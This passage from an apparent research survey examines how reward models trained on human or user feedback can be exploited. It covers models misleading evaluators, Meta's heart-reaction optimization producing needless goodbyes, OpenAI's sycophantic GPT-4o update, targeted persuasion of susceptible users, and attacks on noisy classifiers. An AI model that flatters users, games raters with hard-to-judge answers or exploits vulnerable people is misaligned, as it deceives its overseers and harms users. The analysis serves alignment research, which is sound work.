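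A model may be able to tell raters apart when they talk with it before rating it, because the conversation may reveal their opinions, knowledge and mood, much as it does with users. The same is true when annotators label answers to prompts they wrote. If a developer sends medical questions to one group of raters and legal questions to another, the topic identifies the group even without any conversation.

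Williams and colleagues did not test real users because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They regard Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which models misled human evaluators, as a conservative guide to what training on real users' feedback could do, because paid annotators should be harder to game. That experiment is weaker evidence for their claim than it was in 2024, since faults in its training setup may have caused much of the measured effect.

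### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on real reactions to predict whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. Meta optimized a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for this prediction together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions in a live test on users of its chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each version.

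| Weight on Love Reactions | Change in Love Reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the data used to train the reward model, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one as they end a conversation. The most strongly optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Their tone also became more cheerful, so the extra hearts may have come from the tone rather than the goodbyes. The 9.7% rise is quite uncertain. Han and colleagues report a confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%, and they assume independent prompts even though one user could send several.

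Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. A user who hated a reply and a user who just didn't react both counted as a zero, so the signal recorded hardly any dislike. Suppose an exploit raises the reaction rate of 2% of users from 0.1% to 2% and cuts everyone else's rate by a quarter. The overall rate rises to about 0.11%. With feedback this sparse, an exploit that pleases a few people can succeed without the model recognizing them.

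Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Their reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input, so in principle it could have rewarded different behaviour with different people. But they compared types of use rather than types of user, so their results don't establish that the model targeted particular users.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened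 the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

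The sycophancy was mostly a failure of averaging, since people found the model too agreeable in general. OpenAI reported that users' stored memories sometimes made it worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. The company published no breakdown by user and no test of the new reward signal by itself, so we don't know how much memory or the reward signal contributed.

### How much does personalization add?

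*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalized model could fit its manipulation to one person's values and vulnerabilities, whereas propaganda has to appeal broadly. The largest direct measurement suggests that, at least in politics, most of the persuasive effect comes from broad appeal rather than personalization.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. First, they added the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt. Second, they trained the model on conversations that came with this information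 and nine further details, such as age and party. Third, they gave the same information to a reward model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Selecting replies with a reward model also added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for models their developers had already trained extensively. This selection made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

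If nearly everyone responds best to the same dense list of apparent facts, choosing a message for each person can't improve much on the best message for all. However, a small average gain can include a large effect on a few people. In the worked example, targeting gains only 0.9 points over honesty, but it raises approval among the susceptible 2% by 45 points. Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on political issues, where participants often know the opposing arguments, and people seeking encouragement for a gambling habit may differ more in what they will accept.

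In a newer trial on personal advice, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered their previous conversations, one that had a profile from a survey, or one with no personal information. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed. The chatbots had not been trained on these participants' approval, so the trial measured the effect of having personal information without any pressure to exploit it. Williams and colleagues' simulations included both the information and the pressure, but with artificial users.

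## Does rater noise remove brittle exploits?

An exploit is brittle if it works only under narrow conditions. For example, a sentence may mislead readers in one exact wording but lose its effect if a single phrase changes. A broad exploit, such as a confident tone throughout an answer, works across many wordings, raters and circumstances. Human judgments vary constantly, and whether this variation removes brittle exploits and leaves only the broad ones depends on what varies.

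| What varies | What the average label combines | Exploits that lose most |
|---|---|---|
| How a rater reads the response | Approval of many slightly different versions of it | Those that need exact wording |
| Whether the rater records the intended choice | The intended choice and its opposite | None in particular |
| Who the rater is | Approval by many different people | Those that work on few people |

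### Misreading as smoothing

A rater who skims will skip some words and misread others, so the response that the rater judges differs slightly from the one on the screen. If ε stands for the random change that reading introduces, the average approval of response y is

ã(y) = E[a(y + ε)]

which is an average over responses close to y. Suppose that responses differ along a single scale, and that an exploit adds a bell-shaped bump of extra approval somewhere on it. The bump has height h and width w, measured as a standard deviation. Gaussian reading noise of width σ turns it into a lower, wider bump whose height is

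h · w / √(w² + σ²)

The table compares a brittle exploit of height 5 and width 0.1 with a broad one of height 1 and width 3.

| Width of the noise | Height of the brittle exploit | Height of the broad exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Without noise, the brittle exploit gains five times as much approval as the broad one. With noise of width 1, it gains only about half as much as the broad one. The effect is stronger when responses can vary in more ways. If they vary along two scales and both bumps are round, noise of width 1 reduces the brittle exploit's gain from 5 points to 0.05 and the broad exploit's gain from 1 point to 0.90.

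Noise makes a brittle exploit less rewarding but easier to find, because it spreads the same total approval over a wider range of responses. One unit away from its centre, the exploit adds practically nothing to approval when raters read perfectly, but it adds 0.30 with noise of width 1, because raters sometimes misread a nearby response as the exploit. This gives an optimizer a slope to follow towards a narrow bump that it would never have hit by chance.

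Suppose an argument misleads readers only if they take in all five of its key phrases, and a hurried reader misses each phrase 30% of the time. The argument then works on 17% of readings. If any one of the five phrases is enough, it works on 99.8%. Training on hurried judgments would therefore favour exploits that include the same misleading point several times.

The merits of an honest answer can be brittle too. A proof needs every step, and the value of a warning may depend on the word "not". When raters skim, such answers lose approval for the same reason that brittle exploits do.

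### Randomized smoothing

Engineers use this effect deliberately to protect classifiers. One way is randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, here with Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an image to change that answer. With two labels, suppose the classifier gives the right one with probability p, above one half, when the noise has standard deviation σ. No alteration shorter than

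R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

The proof compares the distribution of noisy copies of the original image with that of the altered image. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies labeled correctly can't fall far. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a straight line perpendicular to the alteration, and the share falls to exactly one half when the alteration reaches length R.

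On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 49% of images against alterations of length 0.5, but on only 12% against those of length 3. An alteration of length 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Larger guarantees required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%.

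The theorem holds for any classifier, so in principle the classifier could be a person. But the noise has to be Gaussian and of known size, and a tired rater's mistakes are neither. The guarantee also covers only small changes, while the divergence penalty in language model training lets the policy switch to a completely different response.

Smoothing has no effect on some weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues show that it leaves a two-label linear classifier unchanged, because noise toward one side of a straight boundary cancels noise toward the other. Similarly, if approval rises steadily with an answer's length, misreading some words as longer and others as shorter doesn't change the average approval. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as evening out the jagged parts of a classifier's boundary, which a straight boundary doesn't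 have.

Sitawarin and colleagues mention the same explanation for random image transformations, which may remove winding parts of the boundary where adversarial examples often lie. But their own attack reduced accuracy to 6%, so most of the images must have had weaknesses broad enough to survive the transformations.

### Random label flips

A rater who reads both responses correctly but clicks the wrong button does not average approval over nearby responses. If a random share f of all labels flips, a response that would have won with probability p wins with probability

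(1 − 2f)p + f

When f is 25%, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Flips at this rate halve the lead over 0.5 for brittle and broad exploits alike. All responses keep their rank as long as f is below one half and equal for every pair.

More labels make up for the loss. Near an even split, a lead half as large takes four times as many labels to measure with the same relative precision. The pair that started at 0.80 needs 5.7 times as many, because labels also vary more when the odds are closer to even. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies language model training with labels flipped at a fixed rate. Its theory assumes that the developer knows this rate, though in practice the developer tunes it on held-out data. Someone who knows the flip rate f and observes a win rate q can recover the original probability as (q − f)/(1 − 2f), which also restores the exploit's full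 lead.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. By that standard, uniform flips are harmless. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, but the penalized objective also depends on the size of the score differences. Flipping a quarter of the labels shrinks the 0.80 pair's difference from 1.39 to 0.62, so the policy favours the winner less unless the developer lowers the penalty τ.

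If some responses cause more flips than others, the ranking can change. Suppose careful raters would choose a poor answer over its typical rivals 20% of the time and a mediocre answer 40% of the time. If the poor answer is so convoluted that raters flip 40% of the labels on it, but none on the mediocre answer, it wins 44% of its comparisons and outranks the mediocre one. A model can then exploit the raters just by making poor answers hard to judge. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that were harder to read, although that experiment didn't isolate this effect.

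Attacks on classifiers show that uniform flips offer little protection against an optimizer that accounts for them. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) studies attackers who see only a classifier's final label. It uses the same formula for flips and gives noisy human answers as one example of what the formula can describe. The standard attack, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It repeatedly halves the distance to the original image to locate the classifier's boundary, then tries small random changes to find which way to move along it. One flipped answer during the halving can send the search to the wrong place.

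On images of handwritten digits, flipping 5% of the classifier's answers made the standard attack's alterations almost four times as large, and flipping 10% made them six times as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a version that estimates the noise near the boundary and makes as many extra queries as it needs. Its alterations stayed as small as they were without noise, because flips make the boundary harder to find but don't move it. At 10% flips, it used about 37% more queries than the standard attack. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority answer required more than twice as many queries as the new version, and the alterations were still twice as large.

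### Different raters

Averaging over different raters dilutes exploits that work on only a few of them. But however much the raters differ, they all judge the same text. If they all read it correctly, averaging doesn't dilute an exploit that misleads everyone, even one that depends on a sentence's exact wording.

It may be impossible to tell from preference labels alone whether raters differ from one another or are each inconsistent. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each rater's choice is completely predictable but depends on a personal bias for or against each response. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the pooled choices fit the formula exactly. They add that the formula also follows if the raters' evaluations are fixed and their choices are random.

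Image classifiers can show what happens when something is optimized against varied judges. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed alterations to photographs that would fool ten networks at once. These alterations also fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the category and the test. In an informal check, one photograph of a cat altered to resemble a dog looked more dog-like to people when the alteration was optimized against more networks. Averaging over the ten networks apparently selected alterations with a broad effect.

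### How noise exposes small biases

A small bias can show in an inconsistent rater's choices but not in a perfectly consistent rater's. Suppose an exploit adds 0.1 points to a response's appeal. Without the exploit, the response is 0.2 points less appealing than half of its rivals and 0.2 points more appealing than the other half. A rater who always picks the more appealing response chooses this one in exactly half of the comparisons, with or without the exploit, because 0.1 points never changes which response is more appealing.

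If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the response with the exploit beats the weaker rivals 57.4% of the time and the stronger ones 47.5% of the time, for an average of 52.5%. With 1,600 labels, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points, so the expected lead over 50% is two standard errors. The exploit then has about a 98% chance of winning the majority, which raises the learned score whether or not the lead is statistically significant.

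Rater noise matters most for exposing a bias when few of the competing responses are close in appeal to the one being rated. If some were within 0.1 points of it, the exploit would sometimes change even a perfectly consistent rater's choice.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a related effect in robots that infer people's goals from their actions. In all three environments tested, a robot could learn more from some kinds of irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, provided it had a correct model of the irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may act differently under two goals that would lead a rational person to act the same way.

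### What noise costs an attacker

Noise can stop an attacker who has to learn about a classifier by querying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested a defense that adds noise to each image, with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range. On ImageNet, the average success rate of six attacks, each with 20,000 queries, fell from 87.9% to 10.0%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The noise hurts attackers far more than ordinary users because many attacks make most of their queries near the classifier's boundary. During four attacks on CIFAR-10, the noise changed between 19% and 39% of the classifier's answers, compared with 2% on ordinary images.

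*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works when the attacker sees the classifier's scores. The attacker estimates a slope by comparing the score of an image with that of a slightly altered copy, and the defense adds fresh noise to both. The effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's alteration. If they are equally large, the theoretical limit on the number of queries needed is about six times as high as without noise, and if the noise is ten times as large, the limit is about 230 times as high.

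An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. On CIFAR-10, one attack almost never failed when its steps were as large as the noise. But large steps give a coarser estimate of the slope. On ImageNet, making them five times larger raised two attacks' failure rates from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

Averaging repeated answers also helps the attacker. Qin and colleagues found that averaging ten answers at each point cut one attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 34%, but each success took four times as many queries. Another attack's failure rate fell from 30% to 12% with the same query limit.

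Byun and colleagues conclude that repeating queries does worse than a plain attack with the same number of queries. Their figures support this for HopSkipJump at 10,000 queries, but not at higher query counts. With 200,000 queries, the plain attack succeeded on 31.0% of images, while an attack that took a vote over 20 answers at each point succeeded on 46.6%. Without the defense, the attack succeeded on 89.2% with 10,000 queries.

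Qin and colleagues argue that averaging gives an attacker limited help, because their upper bound on the attack's error stays high however many answers the attacker averages. But an upper bound can't show that the attack must do badly. They also point out that the noise changes the attacker's objective to a smoothed version of the classifier's score. With enough averaging, an attacker could still exploit any weakness broad enough to remain after smoothing.

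Defenders can even do the averaging for the attacker. Qin and colleagues object to voting over many noisy copies partly because it gives the attacker a more accurate estimate of the gradient. Pooling preference labels has a similar effect in language model training.

The policy trains against a reward model, so it also resembles an attacker who trains a substitute network and attacks that instead of the target. Byun and colleagues don't expect input noise to stop such attacks. When they tested an attack that combined queries with gradients from substitute networks, noise alone was not an effective defense.

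Raters' misreadings can still change what the reward model learns to approve. Even without rater noise, a brittle exploit would be hard for the reward model to learn, because the exploit's exact wording rarely recurs in the labeled data. But the reward model scores the exact text without skimming it, so rater noise doesn't smooth out any brittle errors that the reward model itself makes. Averaging several reward models may smooth out some of these errors.

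### Small alterations and human choices

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people respond to image alterations designed to fool neural networks. They showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which was noticeable but generally didn't mislead viewers who had unlimited time. With the brief display, people made more mistakes on altered photographs than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration added upside down. When a photograph showed neither category, more than half of people's choices were the category that the alteration favoured.

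The display was brief so that a small bias would show, as it does when noise is added. People with enough time almost always recognize a cat, so a slight pull towards "dog" doesn't show in their answers. A very short glimpse makes mistakes common enough that a small change in how often they occur can be measured.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller alterations. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed neither. When the alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, 52% of choices went the way the networks predicted. In a separate task, people rarely misclassified a single altered picture,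 even with changes of 16 levels, so the bias was too weak to change a clear judgment but could tip some choices between nearly identical pictures.

A network that had played no part in designing the alterations followed them 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that inattention pulls people's choices towards 50%, as random label flips do, but they consider this a minor factor. Inattention could explain the whole difference only if people had guessed on about 94% of trials, so most of the gap reflects people's lower sensitivity to the alterations. But Veerabadran and colleagues also warn that an effect that is weak in each person can be reliable across a population. A choice rate two percentage points above 50% is two standard errors from chance after about 2,500 independent choices.

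*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical, finding only weak agreement between people and networks, which varied greatly across people and images. In five further experiments that controlled factors such as the choice of images and the available answers, agreement dropped to near chance. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. This doesn't rule out a bias as small as the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured. Guessing from superficial features can also be enough for an exploit, since an optimizer needs only a feature that shifts people's choices.

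All three studies used pictures, so they don't measure how much misreading smooths people's approval of text. Researchers could measure this by asking careful and hurried raters to judge optimized responses and lightly reworded copies. If misreading smooths approval, hurrying should weaken exploits that fail after rewording more than those that survive it.

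## How much do raters disagree, and how much of it is noise?

When two people compare the same two responses from a language model, they pick the same one roughly three times out of four. They could disagree because raters are inconsistent and might choose differently tomorrow, or because they reliably want different things. Most published figures can't be used to separate these causes, because in most datasets each person judges a pair only once.

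### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time when picking between two responses, and a quarter of the time when picking among four. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four texts and matched one of the paper's authors 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, both well above the 25% expected by chance.

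Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each answered at random but kept their own overall frequency of each answer. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks the left-hand response half the time. They would agree on 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 50% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

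Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers are the same. In one quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero.

Some studies instead report how often raters agree with the majority. This figure is inflated if the rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Three raters who vote by tossing coins would agree with the majority 75% of the time, because all three match in a quarter of cases and two of the three match in the rest.

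Measured disagreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared computer-generated research ideas, human annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In the rest, one saw a tie and the other had a preference. *Style Over Substance* (2023) notes a similar gap in an earlier study, where language models and people agreed about 80% of the time when ties and inconsistent judgments were excluded, but about 60% when they were included.

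### Why one figure can't separate noise from taste

Let P_j again be the probability that rater j chooses response y over y′, and P its average over all raters. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

A = P² + (1 − P)²

Only the average P appears in this formula. In one panel, each rater might vary from day to day, choosing y 84% of the time. In another, 84% of raters might always choose y and the other 16% always choose y′. Agreement is 73% in both panels, although the disagreement comes only from rater noise in the first and only from rater heterogeneity in the second.

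Asking the same people again tells the panels apart. Test-retest consistency, R, is the probability that a rater makes the same choice both times:

R = E_j[P_j² + (1 − P_j)²] = A + 2 · Var(P_j)

Here Var(P_j) is the variance of the raters' individual probabilities. The first panel has a consistency of 73%, the same as its agreement, and the second has a consistency of 100%. The share of disagreement that comes from noise is (1 − R)/(1 − A), and the rest comes from lasting differences between raters. The same calculation works for averages over many pairs. The table applies it to an agreement of 73%.

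| Test-retest consistency | Disagreement from rater noise | Disagreement from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that a rater's two judgments are related only through that rater's lasting preferences. Raters who remember their first answers will be more consistent, so the calculation will underestimate noise. If raters' tastes change between sessions, they will be less consistent, and the calculation will count the change as noise.

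Collecting judgments from more people doesn't show how much of their disagreement is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority vote of three labelers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The vote may have cancelled random mistakes, but fixed differences in taste could produce a similar rise. Suppose that every pair of summaries has a more popular one, which a random person picks 83% of the time. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with another person 78% of the time. These figures depend only on the 83%, so they are the same whether the other 17% of choices are random mistakes or come from people who consistently prefer the less popular summary.

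Repeated ratings are easy to collect from language models but much rarer from humans. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 55.3% of the variance in repeated language-model scores came from differences between questions and 44.7% from variation on the same question.

### Published agreement rates

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites human agreement of 76% for summarization and 73% for general instructions. The 76% figure apparently refers to agreement between labelers and researchers, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports as 77% ± 2 points. The 73% figure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who supplied the training data.

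Two later datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, were built from several judgments of every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released and analyzed the individual judgments in *Diverging Preferences*. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether a response broke a particular stated rule.

| Study or dataset | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Choose the better summary | Labelers with each other | 72% |
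| | | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Rank responses to instructions | Labelers who supplied training data, from a team of about 40 | 72.6% |
| | | Separately hired labelers | 77.3% |
| MultiPref | Choose the better response | 4 per pair | κ = 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 per pair | κ = 0.39 |
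| *EUDAIMONIA* | Decide whether a response breaks a stated rule | 3 pairs of raters | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |

The kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 count similar ratings as partial agreement, such as a slight and a strong preference in the same direction, so they aren't directly comparable with the last row.

Screening raters did not guarantee higher agreement. The InstructGPT team screened its training labelers for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful responses, but a separately hired group that was not screened agreed with each other more often.

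Agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. In the summarization study, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. They may have pointed out details that their colleagues had missed, but they may also have persuaded colleagues to adopt their taste.

### What happens when raters judge a pair again

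*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test-retest study with recent models' responses. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier questions, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

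With 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a standard error of at least 5 points. Some participants who did not repeat a preference had switched to "about the same" rather than reversed it. Even so, many of these preferences changed within three days.

Combining this figure with the 73% agreement from other studies would give a negative amount of heterogeneity, which is impossible. The studies used different pairs, and the answers in this one were probably harder to choose between. Separating heterogeneity from noise requires both measures on the same pairs, but each pair in this study had only one rater because the answers used that person's own information.

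Raters' consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. People may be less likely to change their minds about how similar two responses are than about which is better.

### Why raters diverge

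Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000, not counting disagreements where every rater had only a slight preference or none. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 such pairs in each dataset, then three of them classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes.

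| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals and overlap with the one shown. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The "errors" category covers faults in the responses, which some raters may have missed or considered minor.

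The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The list has no category for a careless click or a passing mood, so if one response is much longer than the other and a rater chooses at random, the disagreement can look like a difference in taste for length. The classifiers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Disagreements in the study often have a reasonable explanation, but finding out how often that explanation is right would require repeated ratings.

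*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that several answers can be plausible, so variation among careful annotators isn't necessarily error. Forcing a choice can also make raters seem to disagree when they don't, since two raters who find both responses acceptable may pick different ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore separates the effects of forced choice from raters' mistakes and from differences in interpretation.

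Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models recognize divisive pairs, meaning pairs of responses that raters disagree about. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the gap between the two responses' scores. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, had average gaps of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most saw a tie and 1.22 when they diverged. The last figure is about halfway between the other two, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on divisive pairs as similar to those on pairs with high agreement.

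Clearer evidence comes from another of their tests, which checked how well reward models could tell strongly divisive pairs from others. Standard reward models trained on these datasets gave the divisive pair the smaller score gap in only 44 to 49% of random comparisons with another pair, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained to predict a distribution of ratings instead of a single score did better, at 58 to 65%. Some of the disagreement is therefore predictable from the text. This doesn't show that it comes from lasting differences in taste, since some pairs may also make individual raters less consistent.

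### Inconsistency with a direction

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing data by comparing the same person's ratings of identical or similar items. In PRISM, they found 683 closely matched pairs, and the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of them.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, but the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the rater probably had no real preference, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54. These counts cover only the large inconsistencies, so they don't mean that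 most ratings in PRISM lack a preference.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts, but in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference in rating could be reasonable. The prompts in the other three pairs had the same meaning in different words. On these, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

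The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. This helps explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The rating scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 can rarely give two prompts ratings 15 points apart, so they will count as both consistent and severe. On a limited scale, lapses can also shift the average. Suppose careful raters would give a prompt 90, but a fifth of ratings are random numbers between 0 and 100. The average falls to 0.8 · 90 + 0.2 · 50 = 82, even though the lapses reflect no opinion about harm. If lapses lower the population's average this way, the 8-point drop is part of the shared error, and collecting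 more ratings won't remove it.

The 18.6% figure also needs a baseline, because removing annotators at random would reverse some close majorities too. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

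Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a test-retest check even though they are rating different qualities.

### Noise estimates without repeated ratings

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise in five public datasets without having them rated again. They used Cleanlab, software that flags examples whose labels conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

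| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are hard to interpret as error rates. If two raters each made independent mistakes on 3.6% of pairs, they would disagree on 7% of pairs, but raters in HelpSteer2, HelpSteer's successor, diverged on 24%. If each made mistakes on 39% of pairs, they would disagree on 48%, almost as often as if they chose at random.

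A classifier can also disagree with a label because it lacks information the rater had. Pan and colleagues' sample count for HH-RLHF is twice the number of comparisons in its training set, so Cleanlab apparently scored each response without the one it was compared with. A poor response that the rater preferred to a worse one would then look mislabeled.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an existing reward model to score both responses in each pair. In four datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the reward model disagreed with the recorded winner in 20 to 30% of pairs, several times the shares that Cleanlab flagged in those two datasets. Both methods measure disagreement between a model and a label, so the result depends on the model.

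Shen and colleagues found indirect signs of noise in HH-RLHF. As they flipped more labels at random, reward models trained on HH-RLHF became uncertain sooner than models trained on most of the other datasets. They suggest its labels may have been noisier to begin with. But they also found its paired responses were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, and careful raters may split evenly between two nearly identical responses.

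Flagged labels can still help developers find examples worth checking, but these estimates can overstate or understate rater noise. A classifier trained on the majority's choices may treat a minority's stable preferences as noise. It may also learn the raters' shared errors and fail to flag the labels that contain them.

### What an optimizer can learn from disagreement

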